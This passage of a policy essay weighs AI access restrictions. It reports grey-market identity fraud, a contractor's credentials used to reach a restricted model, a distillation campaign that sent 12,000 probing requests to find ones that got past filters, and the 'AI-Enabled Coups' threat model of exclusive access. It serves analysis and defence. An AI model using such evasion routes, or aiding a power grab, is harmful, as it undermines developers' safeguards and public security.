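| Copying a model's abilities from its answers | The developer's hold on the capability | Detection while the copying is under way |
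| Theft of the model | Every control the developer runs | Computer security beforehand |
| A comparable model with no gatekeeper | All of these controls at once | Repairing weaknesses before it arrives |

People often combine these routes. A reseller may use false identities to open accounts, and a company that wants to copy a model may buy access from the reseller.

### Borrowed names and resold accounts

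*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on a profile by Zilan Qian to describe a large grey market that sells access to American AI models in China, where their developers don't offer them. Brokers supply fake identity documents, and if those fail, they recruit real people in low-income countries to pass the check in person. The developer then correctly verifies the recruit's identity but still doesn't know who the recruit is acting for.

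Most buyers don't seem to be attackers. Uren lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. They pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers exploit free sign-up credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies. Some resellers also charge for a leading model but supply a cheaper one.

These prices suggest that identity checks on ordinary accounts are cheap to evade. Bans add little to the cost if the reseller has plenty of spare accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. But Uren describes a market in ordinary accounts, and it would be much harder to mass-produce accounts in a tier that admits a few hundred organisations by name.

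### The Discord group that got Mythos

A small tier has a different weakness, which is that access can leak through the staff and suppliers of any organisation in it. A handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

Bloomberg first reported the access two weeks later, on 21 April. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group had used the model regularly since the first day, though not for cybersecurity. The access therefore lasted at least about two weeks. Tech Brew (2026) points out that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, did.

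One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used this person's credentials along with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. They tried Mythos on harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

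Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access affected its own systems. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from Bloomberg rather than from its own monitoring. Requests to build a website were unlikely to trigger an alarm about hacking.

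Better vetting of the 40-odd outside organisations would not have helped, because the contractor worked for the gatekeeper. The unauthorised access caused no known harm only because the people who got in were just curious about the model. A criminal group with the same login would have had at least two weeks to use a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

### Many attempts at one filter

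Bypassing a safeguard doesn't require a special account, as the Amazon researchers showed with Fable 5, and attackers can make many attempts. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent over 12,000 test requests to find which ones got past protections against copying Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defences blocked the vast majority, but the AI company then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, 12,000 attempts still produce about 12 successes. The developer therefore needs to notice the failed attempts and close the accounts before the attacker finds something that works.

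### Copying a model through its answers

The campaign used distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models. A rival that does this without permission can reproduce some of a model's abilities without obtaining its parameters, and can then decide who may use the copy.

Anthropic made three sets of accusations against Chinese companies in 2026. It gave the February and September figures in its own publications and the June figure in a letter to two US senators, which Euronext reports. The daily averages in the table are these figures divided by the number of days each covers.

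| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
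| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The February figures add up to about 16.6 million, which fits Anthropic's headline figure of over 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The two figures for Alibaba can't be added because they overlap from 1 May to 5 June. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell in that period, about 122 million would remain for the following 56 days. That is 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. Either the copying sped up after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

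The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The June letter mentions almost 25,000 accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the September figure, a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The larger number may include accounts that Anthropic banned and Alibaba replaced, while the smaller one covers accounts active at the peak. The number of accounts is not a reliable measure of how much a company copied.

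These are accusations by a competitor, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Some support comes from OpenAI, which, according to Just Security, told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

It is also unclear how much ability 151 million exchanges can transfer. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help someone acquire dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with nearly everything. If so, a rival can copy much of what makes the model useful for virology even when a filter blocks questions about viruses. The copy also doesn't inherit the original's safeguards.

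Restrictions seemed to hinder copying, though. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, tried to copy the hacking ability of the publicly available Fable 5 but eventually gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. One developer's strong safeguards therefore protect the capability only if its competitors have strong safeguards too.

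The law currently adds little protection. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that US export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. Uren says the June directive probably would have prevented distillation of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only by preventing nearly everybody from using them, and doubts that milder measures would work.

### Stealing the model itself

Stealing a model would give an attacker more than distilling it, because the attacker would have the model itself rather than an imitation. There seems to be no public confirmation that anyone has stolen a current leading model.

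In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached sales, personnel and IT data, including salary details and internal messages. Anthropic said they did not reach customer conversations, source code or model parameters. It had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and closed the access that day.

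Personnel records are very different from a model's parameters, which a developer can protect much more heavily. AiSeek is also a news aggregator, so its account deserves some caution. Even so, a patient attacker would need to succeed only once, and a model that only a few organisations may use is a more valuable target than one anybody can rent.

### Why open-weight models set the outer limit

The Discord group got round Anthropic's restrictions in less than a day, but it had only a handful of members and Anthropic could shut them out. When a company publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, anyone can download it, and the company can't recall the copies. Identity checks, monitoring and refusals then no longer stop anyone from using a model that capable.

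A capability can stay restricted only until someone publishes a comparable model for download. After that, vetting is useful mainly for newer models that are better than any downloadable one.

Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up with proprietary ones are fairly close together. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI and one from Mozilla. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months and warned against extending that estimate to other abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later figure from Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier.

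| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, data to 1 September | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber tasks, for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | General scores, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | General scores, for Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

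Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. The report also estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. That seems unlikely, especially if open models improve partly by copying closed ones, so the growth rates are probably less reliable than the estimate of how far open models lag behind.

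A lag in test scores can also be misleading because companies can train models to do well on popular tests. The analyst firm RedMonk instead asked when open models became good enough for practical work. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, RedMonk thinks closed models reached that level in November 2025 and open ones in April 2026, or July at the latest. That gap of five to eight months is somewhat longer than most of the general test scores suggest.

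For a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, a lag of four to seven months from the April announcement would have ended between early August and early November 2026. Barry's narrower estimate would put the end of the lag in October or November, while Anthropic's June forecast for other developers pointed to December or later. Given these dates, nobody planning repairs should have counted on having until 2027.

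The lag also depends on the restrictions. If rivals learn by copying a model's answers, keeping the model away from them should lengthen the lag. The effect may be modest for Mythos 5, because rivals could still try to copy its public version, Fable 5.

### Four months or seven, three months or six

Suppose an unrestricted equivalent appears $L$ months after the restricted model, and defenders need $D$ months to repair the flaws they find with it. The time to spare is

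$$M = L - D.$$

If $M$ is positive, defenders finish the repairs $M$ months before the unrestricted model arrives, and the restriction continues to help them during those months. If $M$ is negative, attackers get an equivalent model while some flaws are still open. The table also shows how long attackers could exploit the flaws with and without the restriction, assuming they can use the model as soon as it is available to them.

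| $L$ | $D$ | Time to spare | Exposure without restriction | Exposure with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months | None |
| 7 months | 3 months | 4 months | 3 months | None |
| 4 months | 6 months | −2 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 month | 6 months | None |

Restriction works across the whole range of estimated lags when repairs take three months, but when they take six, it leaves a gap if the lag is shorter than six months.

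A restriction can still help when the result is negative. If the lag is four months and repairs take six, the restriction cuts the exposure from six months to two. In general, it removes $\min(L, D)$ months of exposure, where $L$ is the lag and $D$ is the repair time, so extending the lag beyond $D$ adds only a safety margin.

The calculation assumes that defenders get the model on the first day. If they have to wait $A$ months for access, the time to spare falls to $L - A - D$. For the organisations that joined Project Glasswing about two months after it began, a lag of four months and repairs that take three would leave

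$$4 - 2 - 3 = -1,$$

so they would finish a month too late. A vetting process that is slow to admit defenders can therefore use up the time that it was meant to give them.

### How long do repairs take?

No single value of $D$ fits all defenders. A company that fixes its own product, as Mozilla did with Firefox, can publish repairs within weeks. Volunteers who maintain free software take longer. Garrity's check of Anthropic's ledger implies that they fix 9% of the remaining flaws every five months, and at that rate they would need around three years to fix half. The real pace is probably faster, because many of the reports in the ledger must have been recent when he counted them, but it would have to be several times faster for them to fix half within seven months.

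A published patch doesn't protect anyone until they install it. Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit newly patched flaws on computers that haven't been updated, and an understaffed hospital may be among the victims. After the Mythos incident, Fortune (2026) similarly wrote that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed.

A better question is therefore what share of the serious flaws defenders can close within the lag, starting with the software most people depend on. If they repair 80% of those flaws before an open equivalent appears, the restriction has achieved a great deal, even though $D$ for the whole list is longer than $L$.

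### Is a delay worth having?

Critics can fairly say that these controls only delay access, that the delay is short, and that the controls are a nuisance while they last. The best reply is that each new model brings a new delay. If attackers always get a capability four to seven months after defenders, defenders keep their lead even though no particular capability stays restricted. But each stronger model also finds new flaws, and defenders who repair flaws more slowly than new models find them will have a growing backlog despite repeated head starts.

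A second reply is that higher costs stop weaker attackers. This is partly true because the best open models are too large for most people to run. Tom's Hardware reports that the Kimi K3 file is about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up includes 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. An individual with a gaming computer is therefore more than four months behind.

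That individual can rent access to a large open model, though, often for much less than a closed model costs. The company that hosts it could become another gatekeeper by vetting customers and filtering their requests, but it doesn't have to do either. The cost of chips probably wouldn't deter a government or a large criminal group much. Restrictions also don't always make access expensive, as the grey-market discounts on Claude show. Restrictions seem most likely to stop people with little money and no contacts, who could still do serious damage with a very capable model.

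The third reply is that some abilities spread more slowly than others. The lag Barry gives for cyber abilities is about twice the 93 days in Raschka's general comparison, although the two used different models and measures. The AI Security Institute's warning applies here, because a lag measured on hacking may be shorter or longer than the lag in biology. @IT also mentions the argument that making a biological or nuclear weapon is far harder in practice than attacking software. Someone who downloads a model with expert knowledge of virology still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it.

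Flaws are also hardest to repair in biology, because nobody can update the human immune system the way a software company can send a fix to millions of computers. If a defence against some new danger took 24 months, a seven-month delay would still leave people exposed for 17 months. Delay is still useful when a single attack could be catastrophic, but it can't be the main protection unless the ability spreads far more slowly than hacking has.

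### What restricting open weights would take

A government that wanted a longer delay could try to stop companies from publishing dangerous models. It would need to test whether a model is too dangerous before the model is published, because downloaded copies can't be recalled. The ban would also need to cover developers in other countries. RedMonk finds that the largest and most capable open models are nearly all Chinese, so an American law against publishing weights wouldn't affect most of them.

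In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. Businesses objected quickly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed it by that weekend. A ban on use would have restricted law-abiding American businesses but not attackers.

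Stopping publication in China would require China's cooperation or heavy pressure. Uren doubts that the United States has enough leverage. In June it prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but then held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. An agreement between the two governments could work better if both feared the same misuse, but each would have to trust the other's tests and stop companies from leaking models they had agreed to withhold.

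Short of a ban, governments could ask developers to publish a model only after defenders had used it for $D$ months. This would lengthen the lag where it matters, and the model would still be released. Some companies already wait. RedMonk reports that companies are taking longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, increasingly for commercial reasons instead of safety reviews. Meta has moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. Licence terms won't stop criminals who already have the file, but a delay before publication affects everyone.

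Any such delay also hurts defenders who can't get a closed model to help them. When Hugging Face was under cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used Zhipu's open-weight GLM to defend itself. If Zhipu had still been waiting for permission to publish GLM, Hugging Face would have had to win a gatekeeper's approval in the middle of the attack.

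## Do these controls concentrate power in the gatekeepers?

The companies whose safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests could still run the same models themselves with the safeguards off. A restricted capability still exists, and whoever runs the restriction has it. Critics of operator control therefore worry that it protects people from a large number of weak users by making a small number very strong. Their argument runs like this:

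1. A powerful tool gives its operators an advantage over people who don't have it.
2. Restricting the tool keeps that advantage from everyone else.
3. Gatekeepers choose who gets the tool, and nobody can exclude the gatekeepers.
4. If the advantage is large enough, people outside the group can't stop its members from abusing it.
5. So restriction may replace many small risks with one large one.

### How big an advantage, and for how long?

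Approved access to restricted models gives some advantage in cybersecurity. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and Axios reported in June that access to models now matters too. It was unclear then whether approved users would find flaws and build products that other firms couldn't match. The evidence since is mixed. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find far more flaws than before, but other companies repaired many flaws with a model that anyone could buy.

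Restricting a model preserves the advantage of those with access only for the few months until a comparable open-weight model appears. But a developer that keeps building stronger models renews its own lead and that of the defenders it admits. A few months matter a great deal to an attacker who wants to break into a ministry next week, though they may not matter much in a market where contracts last for years.

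Nobody can exclude the developer from using a model, because the developer has to train and test it before there is anything to restrict. Governments and customers are in a weaker position. A government usually needs a company to supply the model, although it can threaten that company, and customers can lose access overnight.

Outsiders could stop a company from abusing the AI tools of 2026. Even the developer of the best hacking model has no police force, its staff can resign or talk to reporters, and a court can order it to stop. The argument that outsiders couldn't stop an abuse therefore applies mostly to much stronger systems, or to gatekeepers that already have soldiers.

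### One chance in a million

Suppose each person who can use a tool has the same small chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, independently of everyone else. If $N$ people can use it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and there are a million users, $P$ is about 63%. With 200 users it is about 0.02%, so restriction looks like an enormous improvement.

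But if each of the 200 organisations gives access to 500 staff, 100,000 people can use the tool and the chance is 9.5% a year. Over ten years it reaches 63%, the same as for a million users in one year. The number of people with a login matters much more than the number of organisations. Limiting each organisation to five named users would bring the yearly chance down to 0.1%.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented. Vetting should lower it for the people it admits, and if it falls to a tenth of that, the 100,000 staff present a yearly risk of about 1%. But those staff are more skilled than the public and face fewer filters. Their choices also probably aren't independent, because they take orders from the same managers. A general who wants to misuse a tool can order any of 500 subordinates to do it.

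The formula also leaves out severity. Someone who attacks a hospital with a powerful hacking model does less damage if the hospital has already used an equivalent model to find and repair its own flaws. If $H$ is the average harm from one misuse, the expected harm in a year is roughly

$$E \approx N\,p\,H.$$

Cutting the number of users from a million to 100,000 divides $N$ by ten. This lowers expected harm only if each misuse does less than ten times as much harm as before, now that hardly anyone else has a comparable tool.

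| Who can use the tool | People | Chance of at least one catastrophe a year | Increase in severity that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 1,000,000 | 63% | |
| 200 organisations, 500 users each | 100,000 | 9.5% | 10 times |
| 200 organisations, 5 users each | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| 200 individuals | 200 | 0.02% | 5,000 times |

It's hard to imagine even a hundredfold increase for bank fraud, but a very large increase is conceivable for seizing control of a government. An attempt that meets capable opponents might fail within days, while an unopposed one could succeed and keep control for decades.

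The calculation should also include the developer's own staff. Suppose ten of them could use the unrestricted model without anyone's approval, and that the temptation raises each one's chance of misuse to one in 10,000 a year. Together they would add 0.1%, five times as much as 200 approved individuals. They would add the same amount if the model were open to everyone, but restricting it means that nobody outside the developer can match them.

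### What exclusive access could do

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize power using AI systems that match or surpass human experts at things like weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Even dictators have so far needed the cooperation of many people, but soldiers may refuse to fire and officials may leak the plan. If AI can do their jobs, a plotter needs fewer of them.

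The paper describes three mechanisms, which apply to very different degrees when the AI is a tool with no aims.

| Mechanism | How it works | Does it apply to a tool without aims? |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to a leader | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader | Partly. A tool can't run a ministry for months, but it can replace analysts and planners |
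| Secret loyalties | Someone trains an AI to serve them covertly while it appears to serve everyone | No, if the tool really has no aims, though someone could still rig its answers |
| Exclusive access | A few people control capabilities that nobody else can match | Yes, fully |

Exclusive access could come about in fairly ordinary ways. Rising costs might leave only a few developers, and one might pull ahead by using its AI to speed up its research. Its executives, or the officials who supervise them, might then reserve the newest model for themselves, citing security or productivity. Operator control would give them a respectable security argument, whether or not they were sincere.

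The group could then hack into the state's existing military systems, or design weapons without employing engineers who might report it. It might not need to control most of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

An oracle would be enough for much of this. Its owner could ask where an army's computers are weakest, which officers are likely to object and what legal pretext would justify postponing an election. A human adviser might refuse to answer, but an oracle refuses only if someone has trained it to, and a developer can train a version that doesn't. The owner still has to find people to carry out the plan, so keeping AI a tool preserves some of the protection that Davidson and colleagues fear losing. That protection ends when someone turns the oracle into an agent by running it in a loop.

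The paper relies on scenarios and historical comparison, since nobody has tried such a coup. It gives good reasons to think that misuse could become much more severe when one group is far ahead, but it doesn't establish how far ahead the group would have to be.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Concentrated access has commercial effects well before it could enable a coup. Axios reported that other organisations lobbied Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Meanwhile, security vendors were rushing to get frontier models into their products. Selective access also earns money for the developers, both of which were considering stock-market listings. Nothing in the reporting suggests that safety was a pretext, but a company that profits from limiting access has a conflict of interest when it decides how much to limit it.

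Some applicants compete with the company that reviews them. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its product for finding and repairing flaws. A vendor that sells something similar may need Anthropic's approval to use the model that Anthropic already uses in its competing product. There seems to be no public case of a developer rejecting a vendor for being a rival. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish its rejections, so an excluded firm would find it very hard to prove that it was rejected for that reason.

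Fable 5 restricts requests aimed at building rival language models. The restrictions serve safety by making it harder to produce a copy without safeguards, but they also serve Anthropic's own interests by protecting its sales.

Competition between developers limits the damage for now. A security firm that Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI, which runs a similar programme. That would change if one developer pulled well ahead of the others, or if a government drew up a single list of approved customers for all developers.

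### Countries that depend on someone else's model

Axios reported that by early June Anthropic had extended Mythos access to more than 200 companies and governments. A private firm was deciding which governments could use a model it considered too dangerous for the public. Governments outside the first group of about 50 partners had waited two months, except for any that tested the model for Anthropic.

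The US government then showed that it could override the choice. Its June directive covered "any foreign national", with no exception for allies, so on paper a British official and a Chinese intelligence officer were in the same position. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that the customer that sued was Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access. In the same article, Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the British company IO, calls the AI market "very concentrated" and says businesses have rarely tested how well they would cope without a model they depend on.

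Governments have the same problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was launching Cyber Shield, an initiative to use frontier AI in national defence. If Cyber Shield uses American models, US officials could interrupt it without meaning to harm Britain, as they interrupted everyone's work in June.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) mentions reports that the cut-off renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology. Those countries can build their own models or adopt open ones, which are mostly Chinese. Either way, the American gatekeepers lose influence over them, and more models appear from developers that may not restrict anything. A gatekeeper that uses its power too freely will probably shorten the delay its restrictions were meant to create.

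### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The clearest struggle over gatekeeping in 2026 was between Anthropic and the US government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's contract terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without human control).

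The undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that Anthropic had little control over how the Pentagon used its model. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means or directly see how the model was used. A monitor on the government version recorded how risky each request looked, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic afterwards made inquiries to the Pentagon. These accounts illustrate how weak a usage policy is when the customer controls the system and the records.

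In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

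Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He warned that otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

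Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. The cases have had different outcomes so far.

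| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement statute, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | Anthropic lost, by two judges to one |
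| Effect | Struck down that designation and the general ban on contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Its remaining complaint was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but not that it could punish one for speaking out.

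The appeals court in Washington had to apply a broader definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating its design, whatever the company's motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

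This reading could cover many companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests and keeps improving it is in the same position. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

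In April the appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly limited financial loss to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. Courts may therefore do the least to restrain a government gatekeeper during a war, when the government has the most reason to want unrestricted AI.

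On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that this and later administrations could "punish any company that falls out of favor". The officials also pointed out that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he made the formal finding meant to justify it.

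The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That seems hard to defend when the ruling applies to ordinary safety training. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

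### Who should have the veto?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that Anthropic could pose a risk without being a saboteur. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it means well.

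This is itself a good argument about concentrated power. Nobody elected Amodei, and if one company supplied the only usable military AI, its terms of service would effectively become defence policy. A later chief executive could use the same position for much worse ends.

But the two uses that Anthropic refused are closely related to the dangers that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. Mass surveillance helps a government find its opponents, and weapons that need no human operators replace soldiers who might disobey. If anyone should be able to refuse a government something, these uses are strong candidates for refusal. A company with competitors also doesn't have a full veto, because the government can buy from them instead.

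Anthropic had described Claude as the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. By 1 May, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on those systems. Having several suppliers prevented Anthropic from dictating terms to the military. It also made Anthropic's two limits easy to get round, since the Pentagon could look for suppliers who wouldn't insist on them. More gatekeepers mean less concentrated power but also weaker restrictions, and it's hard to see how competition alone could avoid that trade-off.

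A capability without close substitutes gave Anthropic more leverage. Parts of the government apparently still wanted its best model, Mythos, after the president had publicly sworn off the company. In April, Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report that officials were quietly sidestepping the ban to test how well Mythos could hack. Reuters couldn't immediately confirm the report, but Lin wrote in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas.

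The financial pressure was also modest. The Congressional Research Service compares the Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which passed $47 billion in May. Claude also became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the ban. A start-up that depended on defence contracts could hardly have held out for so long. If the appeals ruling stands, companies that are already very powerful will be best able to refuse a government.

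### The case for wide access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He says that only people who hold a model's parameters have its full power, because everyone else gets whatever version the holders choose to offer. If the law confines those parameters to approved companies, the companies and their governments gain a great advantage over the public. By his reasoning, that advantage is more dangerous the more powerful you expect AI to become, so the people who fear AI most should be the most reluctant to let a few organisations control it.

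Howard places controls on access to AI in a long history of elites who thought ordinary people couldn't be trusted with books, schooling or the vote. He argues that societies that spread knowledge and power anyway generally did better. He would rather regulate harmful uses than general-purpose models, since nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm.

An advocate of openness can admit that some people will misuse the tools. Most people won't, and they need the tools too. If there are many attackers and many well-equipped defenders, accidents and crimes will be frequent, but people can learn from them and recover. Recovery is much less likely if one group gains a decisive lead, because that group can also control the police, the courts and the news.

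Gatekeepers also make honest mistakes. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US agency that fights epidemics. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem promptly. A small laboratory abroad could have waited a long time for a similar fix.

The June cut-off, the government's choice of OpenAI's customers and the appeals ruling against Anthropic strengthened Howard's case. All three could have happened even if the people who first proposed vetting customers meant well.

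### The case for keeping some capabilities narrow

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument on the other side. He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a source of electricity. Sharing that knowledge equally would not have protected anybody. Among billions of people, a few want mass destruction for its own sake or don't care whether they survive it, and those few could destroy cities.

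When a tool has very many users, even a tiny chance that each one causes a catastrophe adds up to a serious risk. If 100 million people have the tool and only one in a billion would cause a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 9.5%. Education, prosperity and good policing might make people ten times less dangerous. That would lower the yearly chance to about 1%, which is still terrible if the catastrophe is a pandemic.

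Openness also relies on defenders being able to use the same tool to protect themselves in time, which is hardest against a new virus.

It makes sense to restrict access at first when the danger of a capability is unknown, because nobody can recall a published model. Power is also hard to take back, as defenders of openness can reply, but a delay with a fixed end a few months away is much less likely to entrench anyone than a permanent monopoly.

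Publishing a model may not spread power evenly, since a company with a million chips can run far more copies of it than a university can. Openness disproportionately benefits organisations that own many computers, but someone planning a single attack may need only a few hours on rented ones.

### Which capabilities are more dangerous in few hands?

Each side is right about some capabilities, depending mostly on whether the likely victims can use the same tool to defend themselves and on how much power someone gains by being the only one to have it.

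| Capability | If almost anyone has it | If only a few have it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed help with pathogens | One person could start an outbreak that others can't quickly stop | Little political power, since an outbreak spreads to the holders' own side unless they have a vaccine ready |
| Finding software flaws | More attacks, but owners can find and repair their own flaws | The holders can break into systems whose owners can't check them |
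| Analysing surveillance data | Stalkers and criminals can track individuals | A government can identify opponents before they organise |
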